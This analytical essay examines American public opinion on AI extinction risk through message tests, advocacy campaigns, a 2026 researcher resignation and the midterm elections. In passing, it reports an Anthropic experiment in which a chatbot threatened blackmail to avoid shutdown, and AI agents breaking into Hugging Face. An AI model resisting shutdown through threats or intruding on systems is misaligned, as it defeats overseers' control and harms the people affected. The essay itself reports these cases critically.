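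### Why extinction might fail to mobilize people

The paper offers three psychological reasons for its result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. It says all three are inferences from other fields, without direct experiments on AI.

The first reason is the weakest because it relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview. In a project called Many Labs 4, psychologists at many laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and failed to reproduce the effect.

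The third reason is more persuasive, though the nuclear film *The Day After* looks like a counterexample. The authors count the film, which American television broadcast in 1983, among those that mobilized the public, even though a full nuclear war had never happened either. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If they're right, extinction by AI should become easier to imagine as people see AI systems do real damage. Their message test came before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

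The paper also cites internet search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of Adam Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. One news story can cause such a jump without creating a lasting movement, and the paper concedes that search data are volatile.

Some campaigners draw the opposite conclusion. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urges people to say plainly what they believe about the danger, because listeners respond differently to a speaker who seems ashamed of his concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on a gathering in Berkeley where online video makers learned to spread the extinction message. Someone who fears that everyone will die but campaigns about chatbots also risks getting only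 a law on chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could later apply to more dangerous systems. They accept that a campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots.

The strongest result for direct warnings is the 11-point increase after Yudkowsky's blunt *Time* article. But that study had 50 participants and no control group, and it measured belief, while Seismic measured what people said would make them act. The two findings are compatible, because a message can convince people of a danger without giving them anything to do about it.

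### Parents and children in message tests

The message test offers some support for children as a theme, though not just for parents, since people without children ranked these messages second. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly, and women responded more than men. All three messages about children scored similarly, so the theme seems to appeal to people whatever the wording.

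The test covered children and existential risk as separate themes. Sherman's message, that AI companies may kill your children, combines them, so the results don't show how well it would do. It might benefit from the appeal of messages about children, or suffer because existential risk seems remote.

In August 2026, the American research firm Engagious tested scripts for and against stricter AI safety rules. Its report, *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), describes widespread concern about AI's effects on children's education and development. The claim that AI is "dehumanizing" scored much better than the argument it replaced, and slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. Some conservative men worried that domestic rules would leave China unrestricted, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Respondents also disbelieved many of the health promises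 in the script against stricter rules. These findings are reactions to scripts, and concern about schoolwork is very different from fear of extinction.

The closest randomized test of a child as messenger is about climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), participants read letters that an AI system had written as if from the future. A letter from the reader's own future child did not work meaningfully better than one from an unnamed person of the future. The letters could stir emotion, but they did not lead people to do more. This fits the earlier finding that reminding parents of their children made them care more about their legacy without changing their environmental views. These results may not apply to a real mother speaking on television about AI risk, because the child in the letters was imaginary and climate change is a more familiar danger.

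No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether a parent or someone else delivers a warning about AI and extinction. Researchers could easily run one by showing everyone the same two-minute speech and introducing the speaker to some viewers as a mother of three, to others as an AI researcher, and to the rest by name only. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support for a slowdown. Detecting a difference in actions would require larger groups. If 4 percent of viewers signed a petition when the speaker was introduced as a researcher and 5 percent when she was introduced as a mother, each group would need about 6,700 people for the same chance.

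### How long the effects last

None of these experiments reports a follow-up survey weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory has relied on general research on newspaper opinion pieces, which it summarizes as showing that 15 to 20 percent of readers change their opinion and about half of those changes last. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read opinion pieces on ordinary policy questions, surveyed them again after ten days and after a month, and found that roughly half of the initial effect remained.

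If the effects of extinction messages fade at the same rate, the February 2024 increase in Zurich would shrink from 0.28 points to about 0.14. They might fade faster, because the subject seldom comes up in daily life, or more slowly, because a striking idea is hard to forget.

Even when their effect lasts, newspaper articles change fewer people's minds than campaigners may assume. The Observatory placed articles in two Dutch newspapers with a claimed readership of 1.2 million. If a tenth of those readers looked at the articles, 18,000 to 24,000 would change their minds, and 9,000 to 12,000 would still hold the new opinion later.

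People ordinarily hear about AI repeatedly, so testing the effect of a single article is unrealistic. The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked the share of Americans who name AI, without prompting, among the three most likely causes of extinction in the next century. The share was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that it was 34 percent in the latest survey.

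Each survey had about 300 people, so the latest 10-point rise has a margin of error of about 7 points and is probably real among people who join Prolific. The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't consider the 34 percent very meaningful on its own. It suspects that faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents with AI agents caused the rise. The surveys can't show how much of the change came from the warnings and how much from the events, because each survey asked different people and nobody controlled what they had read.

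## Campaigns, media and news events

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors who feared an AI catastrophe spent about ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade universities, think tanks and governments, but largely did not try to persuade the public. Some thought publicity could start the AI race they wanted to prevent. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* concedes they had a point, because Nick Bostrom's bestseller on superintelligence partly inspired the founding of OpenAI.

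Campaigners now pay for podcasts, advertisements and online videos, and AI companies and their investors pay for their own messages. This spending has attracted a lot of attention, but it's much less clear that it has changed many opinions.

### Sherman and the Center for AI Safety

John Sherman was early in trying to reach people with no interest in technology. He and Louis Berman, a software entrepreneur, founded Dads Against AGI to fund his podcast and advertise it to parents, workers and older Americans. They made short YouTube videos that opened with a meme or a life tip and ended with a warning about AI. They called this "stealth-style" messaging and claimed that 20 to 30 percent of viewers of some of these videos subscribed. They raised about $30,000 in a year, mostly from their audience.

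In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement. His podcast had over 150,000 YouTube subscribers, according to the center's announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. His planned work included starting new podcasts that would use "humor, parental instinct, and other powerful avenues" to reach people outside universities and government, running video advertisements and working with influencers. Sherman said in the announcement that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered."

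Sherman kept the job for a little over two weeks. Transformer reports that clips surfaced from his podcast in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race between them. The Center parted ways with him and said the connotation of such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it learned of the risk.

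Effective altruists argued about the dismissal on their forum. A user called dirk thought Sherman had only predicted what people would do if they understood the danger, and that the Center had given in to a pressure campaign. Another user replied that a public speaker addresses everyone who is listening, including people already inclined to violence. The word "proper" counts against dirk's reading because it expresses approval of the reaction as well as a prediction.

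In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Fortune (2026) reports that police found a manifesto warning of human extinction by AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary talk from "doomers." The suspect had posted on the public forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer points out that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to the violence against oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people. We can't tell from a single attack how much talk of extinction raises the risk of violence, but we can see why an advocacy group would worry about a spokesman who talks about burning down laboratories.

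After leaving the Center, Sherman carried out much of the plan himself. In July 2025 he turned his YouTube channel into a network with several shows, including *Last Laugh*, with comedians, and *Unsafe Mode*, for "moms and dads." The AI Risk Network's *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode* advertised for a volunteer to present the parents' show, which would cover deepfakes, social media, school and work. The volunteer needed no expertise but had to be a parent who was "gravely concerned about AI extinction risk." A host chosen for that concern can speak to parents without representing their views, since most may not share it.

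The network's finances are unusually open for a small campaign. The AI Risk Network lists total funding of about $199,000, including $160,000 from the Center for AI Safety and $25,000 from Berman. It doesn't date the Center's money, which may have come before or after the break with Sherman. The network's costs were about $50,000 a month, so its total funding would have covered about four months. By June 2026, Sherman's public fundraiser, *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, had raised $250 from one donor toward a goal of $300,000.

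That month the Center gave a similar job to Rochelle Nadhiri, who had run communications at the trading company Robinhood and worked at Meta. Its announcement mentioned reaching policymakers, journalists and general audiences, but not parents (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

### Extinction or side roads

In March 2026, at a gathering of PauseAI volunteers in Brussels, Sherman debated Max Winga of ControlAI, the British group that had commissioned YouGov's poll on banning superintelligence. The two argued over whether to talk about extinction directly or to start with harms that people already notice. According to the podcast's episode list, For Humanity's *The Filmmaker Who Sat Across From Sam Altman* (2026), Sherman went into the debate thinking that nothing was working fast enough, and that about 80 percent of the public agreed with the movement but almost nobody turned up.

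The episode notes don't record who took which side, but Sherman made his own preference clear that spring when he told Transformer, "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." Extinction was still his main concern, but he wanted campaigners to seek out people who were worried about their children or about a nearby data center. He also wanted to make unsafe AI "bad for business," an idea he had discussed on the podcast in January with Peter Sparber, who once helped the tobacco industry defeat regulation. Sparber argued that lawsuits and nervous investors change companies more than laws do.

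Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that a movement taking up everyone's concerns will end up dropping the risk of extinction from its agenda. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that whoever has organized voters will shape the law.

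The effect on AI development depends largely on which side issue campaigners choose. Unless the company builds elsewhere, blocking a data center slows AI down a little, even if residents object only to its noise and water use. A law that keeps children away from chatbots protects children but does nothing to slow the development of superintelligence. The message tests in which extinction ranked last support Sherman's approach as a way of getting attention, but they can't show whether people who join over electricity bills will stay to campaign on other AI risks.

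Sherman's own podcast has strayed from its stated subject. He still describes it as "solely about the threat of human extinction from AGI," but in one 2026 episode, listed by The AI Risk Network, he interviewed Jon Billow, whose company installs electrical equipment in data centers, about shortages of that equipment. Billow expects the shortages to delay the industry's plans by five to seven years, which he thinks would give people time to make AI safe. The episode therefore had some connection with extinction, but a listener could also conclude from it that the danger was less urgent than Sherman believes.

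### Creators and advertisers

Other campaigners pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. One paid collaboration with a popular creator received 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects through a program it launched in 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

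Fellowships train creators as well as supporting them. The Frame Fellowship, co-founded by Akshyae Singh, ran for eight weeks in early 2026 with about a dozen experienced creators, seven of them women. Sixty percent of what they published during the program had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as catastrophe. One fellow, the Kenyan-born Janet Oganah, has a mostly female TikTok audience with many viewers from Africa and the African diaspora. She said being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room." Oganah mainly covers AI and work, so the fellowship probably did more to broaden who speaks about AI than to spread the argument about extinction.

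Mox announced a longer, paid fellowship for twenty creators to work full time for three months. It justified the cost by estimating that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. That is cheap, but at that rate the Future of Life Institute's $100,000 a month would buy only 12 million minutes, or less than three seconds a month for each American adult.

Most of these programs don't single out parents, and the groups that do usually campaign about present harms. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, cites a 2025 investigation of Character.AI's chatbots by ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two groups that campaign for children's online safety. Dads Against AGI and *Unsafe Mode* are unusual in appealing to parents about the risk of extinction.

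AI companies have far more money to spend, and they mostly use it to promote the benefits of AI. OpenAI's first television commercial, broadcast during the 2025 Super Bowl, presented ChatGPT as the latest in a line of human advances that began with fire and the wheel. In November 2025 Build American AI, a non-profit tied to a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national policy on AI. That is more than eight times what the Institute plans to spend on its media program each year.

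### September 2026

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post calling a race toward self-improving AI risky. He favored voluntary steps to slow down and possibly binding rules for every company, according to Fortune (2026).

Two days later Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios reported that the post had over 110 million views by September 9, and *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported over 150 million the next day.

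Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, adding that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers also supported Coxon's account. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

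On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. Public First began polling for Politico the next day, and Quinnipiac University began on September 24.

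Coxon's argument wasn't new. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was better because Americans had since turned against data centers. Forlini adds that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's website that summer, which gave people a concrete example of AI out of control, and that Hubinger's quick agreement made the warning harder to dismiss. All these explanations are plausible, but there have been too few such resignations to tell which mattered most.

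Sherman had tried for nearly three years to get ordinary people to engage with AI risk, but the warning that finally reached a mass audience came from an AI researcher, and another made it credible.

### What views and subscriptions count

X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user doesn't read it, and can count the same person more than once. Lichtenberg at one point cites "over 100 million accounts" as evidence that the public is ready for the subject, but the figure was for views. Some viewers scrolled past, others opened the post to mock it, and many already agreed with it.

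Subscriptions take slightly more effort, but they also measure interest rather than belief. Someone who subscribed to Sherman's channel after watching a life tip may never have watched a full episode. One visitor to the network's funding page noticed that the videos had many views but very few likes, and asked whether the network had bought the views. A member of Sherman's team answered that likes are optional and that the network had recently prioritized reach. Her answer didn't settle whether the views were bought. However, Sherman had openly asked donors for money to advertise the channel, and people who see a video through an advertisement are less likely to press "like" than people who went looking for it.

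Someone who makes a video about the danger from AI may not believe in that danger. Hank Green, who hosts a science show that ControlAI sponsored, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us," though he takes the opposing views seriously.

Visible agreement can also mislead. Lichtenberg describes an information cascade, in which people stop relying on their own judgment and copy those who spoke first. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether a warning is true, and each hint is right two times in three. If the first two people say publicly that the warning is true, a third person whose own hint suggests it is false should still agree with them, since two hints outweigh one. Everyone who follows is in the same position. A thousand people may then agree based on only two hints, and both hints will be wrong one time in nine.

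Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran describe a related process, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous reach is no evidence for or against what he said.

A lull in the news can also give a false impression of public concern. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* claimed that people had stopped talking about the end of the world. Yet in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, unprompted mentions of AI as a likely cause of extinction kept rising until at least December 2025.

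### Why a poll taken afterwards can't show an effect

Public First finished its poll a week after Coxon's post and found that most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Nobody appears to have asked the same question in August, so the poll can't show whether the post raised that share.

Even an earlier poll might not have been enough. If Public First had found 60 percent in August and 63 percent in September, the margin of error on the change would have been nearly 4 points, so the rise could have been due to chance. A larger rise would still have had several possible causes, because Pachocki, Hubinger and Amodei all published their views within the same week. Answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question about harm and good barely changed between March and September, which is some evidence against a large shift in general attitudes, but opinion could have moved one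 way over the summer and back in the fall.

Asking people whether they had heard of Coxon wouldn't show whether his post had changed their views. If 70 percent of those who had heard of him feared extinction, compared with 50 percent of the others, the post might have caused the difference, or people who were already afraid might have been more likely to notice it. A pollster would need to have questioned the same people shortly before September 8 and again afterwards. Comparing how much each group's views had changed would account for differences that existed before the post, though people who follow AI news would also have seen other stories that week.

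### Whether advocates manufacture alarm

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn the public as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money."

Some campaigners do inflate their material. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the creators in Berkeley about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," and it then reached 10 million views. He also said that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion." The new title was based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, but he chose it to frighten people into watching.

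Campaign money does not adequately explain alarm on this scale. In April 2023, two years before the Future of Life Institute began funding creators, YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. ControlAI's own videos drew very few viewers. Axios notes that Americans were already growing unhappy with AI over jobs, power bills and data centers before extinction became a mainstream subject. Campaigns may well have turned some of this widespread discontent into concern about extinction.

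Critics also complained that Coxon had frightened people without giving them anything to check. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear," and said that vague fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News noted that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini agrees that Coxon should have been more specific but thinks he made it easier for other researchers to speak.

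The complaint is fair when applied to Coxon's claim that two companies are behaving irresponsibly, because that claim is about the present and a former employee could support it with examples. It is unfair to his prediction, which has to rest on argument because nobody can produce documents to prove what a future system will do.

### Whether companies advertise danger

Other skeptics accuse the companies themselves of using fear as marketing, since a product powerful enough to end the world must also be worth a great deal of money. When Hubinger backed Coxon, Anthropic was weeks from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and many people took his post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing.

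This theory does not easily explain the behavior of the people who gave the warnings. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is a poor way to attract them, because it invites lawsuits and regulation. OpenAI's staff have not kept to one message either. In April its head of global affairs blamed doomers for violence, and in September its chief scientist warned about the race.

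A company that says its technology is dangerous and that it is the most careful developer may be sincere, but it also gives customers and governments a reason to prefer it to its rivals. The industry's super PACs make a similar accusation when they say that the safety movement promotes rules that favor Anthropic. They can point out that two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company. Anthropic answers that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every company, including itself.

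One useful way to test the marketing theory is to check whether the people giving a warning also support rules that would cost them money. Licensing rules that only large companies can afford would fit the theory, but the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want would not, because it would stop Anthropic along with everyone else. Pachocki's binding rules and Amodei's outside evaluators fall somewhere in between, and their cost to OpenAI and Anthropic depends on details that neither company has settled.

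Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticized its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI labs. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

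## Whether public concern becomes votes and law

Americans' worries about AI have begun to affect elections and laws, mainly through anger at data centers and alarm about chatbots. There is little sign that fear of extinction has had the same effect. Most people who expect AI to end humanity say other issues matter more to them.

### Expecting extinction but voting on something else

In the poll that Jain ran for the online magazine The Argument in May and June 2026, 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction was likely, about 93 percent (25 percent of all voters) did not put AI in their top two.

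The remaining 2 percent of the sample is about 60 people. On these rounded figures, about 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. That gap could easily be due to chance or rounding. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two didn't think extinction was likely, so they were probably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

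Some of the 27 percent may have had only a weak opinion or answered carelessly. If that explains most of the gap, the poll overstates how many voters expect extinction, and it is less puzzling that they don't vote on it.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs prefer another explanation, that the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. In their poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares the issue to abortion. Polls largely failed to predict how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022, because many voters didn't react until the Supreme Court had overturned it. An AI disaster might prompt a similar reaction if it were small enough to leave people alive to vote.

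AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Coxon's warning reached a mass audience in September. If remoteness were the only obstacle, these events should have moved AI up voters' list of priorities by October, but it was still near the bottom. This is a rough test, because the break-ins didn't hurt anyone most voters know and may have been too technical to make the risk feel less remote.

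Helplessness could also explain the gap. Even voters who are certain that AI will cause a disaster may sensibly vote on rents and hospital bills if they think no politician can prevent it, or if they see no difference between the candidates on AI.

Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking people who think extinction is likely how soon they expect it and whether a government could prevent it. If those who expect it within ten years rank AI no higher than those who expect it in a century, remoteness is not the reason. The answer would also help campaigners, because voters who feel helpless need a candidate with a believable plan more than another warning.

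### How much AI mattered in the midterms

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Democrats whose platforms included hard-line stances against data centers also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Some commentators called the midterms a data center election.

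Whether that name is fair depends heavily on how pollsters measured importance. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial one. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) puts the share at 56 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026) reports that in an Associated Press survey of roughly 100,000 voters, about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor.

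When pollsters asked people before the election to name the single most important issue, almost nobody chose AI. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent named AI data centers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes many AI rules, cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which the figure was below 1 percent.

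| What the pollster measured | Reported by | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers were at least a major factor in my vote | The Week | 56% |
| AI was a crucial factor in my vote | Los Angeles Times | about 25% |
| AI is one of my top two issues | Jain | 6% |
| AI data centers are the most important issue facing the country | Reason | 3% |
| AI and data centers are the most important issue in deciding my vote | Cato Institute | less than 1% |

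These results are compatible because a voter can call any number of issues major but can name only one as the most important. *Reason* overstates the exit polls when it says they show that a majority considered data centers "a top issue." About nine in ten voters told the Associated Press that the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, which means many of those who said this about AI must have said it about prices too.

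Prices mattered more to voters than AI did. About half called high prices crucial, twice the share who said the same of AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in a Gallup survey published days before the election. The Cato Institute says that a recent Gallup poll ranked AI and data centers tenth of 11 issues, ahead only of climate change.

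AI is still a bigger issue than it was in 2024. Reason points out that nobody would have named data centers as their top issue then. An issue that 3 percent of voters rank first can also decide a close race if most of those voters back the same candidate and would otherwise have split.

### What people voted against

Local ballots provide the most direct evidence of what voters wanted, but sources disagree about the count. Reason found 41 measures related to data centers and says the side against data centers won all but two. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that this side won 40 of 41. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 47 measures, of which 44 passed, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (2026), written for the progressive media group More Perfect Union. The sources may be counting different measures.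 For example, Talking Points Memo includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, which others might leave out.

Slade and colleagues report that 77 percent of the 265,967 votes cast on local moratoriums went against data centers. But that total is only about a quarter of 1 percent of the more than 100 million people who usually vote in a midterm. These voters also weren't a random sample, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. Twenty-one of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and some were only zoning rules.

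The reasons people give for opposing data centers have little to do with extinction. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, reported in Talking Points Memo, 65 percent opposed having a data center built in their community. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent higher utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment," which is close to what safety campaigners ask for, but this category also includes people who simply dislike technology companies.

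These answers also count against Reason's view that electricity prices are voters' main concern about data centers. People mentioned the environment almost three times as often as utility costs. Electricity prices may matter more to voters in states where bills have already risen, but the survey was too small to show this.

CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data center nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. About 6 in 10 voters told the Associated Press that AI would hurt society more than help it. That harm could include lost jobs, cheating at school and a stock market crash as well as human extinction, and none of these exit polls reported a separate figure for extinction.

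### Did AI cost Republicans votes?

Opponents of data centers were more likely to vote for Democrats. In the August survey, 48 percent planned to support the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent the Republican. The researchers still found a connection after accounting for party, ideology and demographic traits, and they suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt the party.

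The influence could also run the other way. A voter who already disliked Donald Trump may have turned against data centers because he praised them throughout the campaign and told Americans that places without them could expect "squalor." The political scientist Gabriel Lenz showed in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that people often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's position. Accounting for party doesn't remove this problem, because independents and Republicans can dislike Trump too.

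Most Republican voters told CBS News that they opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted mostly for Republicans. For these voters, at least, the issue wasn't important enough to change their vote.

According to Reason, Democrats whose ads emphasized data centers tended to do worse than Democrats whose ads didn't. Reason argues that the ads no longer set Democrats apart because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new issue, in which case the ads would look ineffective even if they helped.

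The midterm result has a strong explanation that doesn't involve AI. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump and doesn't mention AI. Most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that he was wrong to attack Iran, and those who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Inflation was 3.7 percent, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

Data centers may have added to a Democratic victory that would have happened without them. This effect is most plausible in states such as Ohio, where Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his Senate campaign. The election was a vote on AI risk only if the term covers data centers' water use, noise and effect on electricity bills.

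### What the industry's money bought

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. It is funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. It is separate from the London polling firm of the same name.

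The networks' largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's main AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and he came second. Because more outside AI money supported Bores than opposed him, his loss is weak evidence that industry spending can defeat a candidate. The result also did little for the industry's policies, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety as well.

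In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Republicans were losing across the country that night, so it is unclear whether the money helped Graham a little, harmed her or made no difference.

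Counting victories is also a poor test of a group's influence on elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that each network had backed primary candidates who went on to win in November. But Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Supporting candidates who would win anyway gives a group a high win rate without changing who sits in Congress, though the winners may remember the group's support.

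The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter attributes the pullback to the public's dislike of data centers and of AI itself. If he is right, public opinion made the industry's support less useful to candidates even though few voters ranked AI as a top issue.

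### Decisions compared with opinion

The table sets five American decisions beside the closest available poll result. The 58 percent figure comes from a Pew survey. Heer (2025) cites it in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* to criticize Democratic leaders he accuses of following money over voters. The other figures are from Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, which came after most of these decisions, so they show only roughly what people wanted at the time.

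| Decision | Closest poll result | Did it follow the majority? |
|---|---|---|
| The Senate removes a ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | 58% worry that AI rules won't go far enough, 21% that they will go too far | Yes |
| Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws, December 2025 | The same | No |
| California and New York pass safety laws for the largest AI developers, 2025 | 86% want developers to meet independent safety standards | Partly |
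| Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord, September 2026 | The same | Mostly not |
| Congress passes no ban on superintelligence | 47% want companies to slow down, 30% to stop until someone can evaluate safety | Unclear |

In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the ban, so the vote was less of a victory for public opinion than it looks. Ted Cruz had promoted the ban and negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. When she abandoned the deal and the ban was clearly going to fail, he and its other supporters voted to remove it too.

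Senators also had reasons unrelated to polls. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected, partly to protect their own powers. Child-safety groups were lobbying too. Blackburn wanted to keep a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

Five months later, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration wanted fewer AI rules, but he said the single national standard he was asking for should leave state child-safety laws alone.

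The state laws are weaker than what most people tell pollsters they want. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's, which Bores co-wrote, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Both address disasters that could kill many people, so they are among the few American laws that come close to addressing extinction. Neither requires a company to pass an independent test before releasing a system.

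The Associated Press reported that the White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee on each company's board. An outside auditor is part of what the 86 percent asked for. But no court can enforce the accord, whereas Quinnipiac had asked about requiring companies to meet standards.

On superintelligence, Congress may not be defying the public at all, because support for a halt depends on what else the pollster offers.

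Laws about chatbots and children have moved faster, after parents such as Megan Garcia spoke publicly about their sons' deaths. In October 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to remind children to take breaks. The same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots unless companies could show that the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms.

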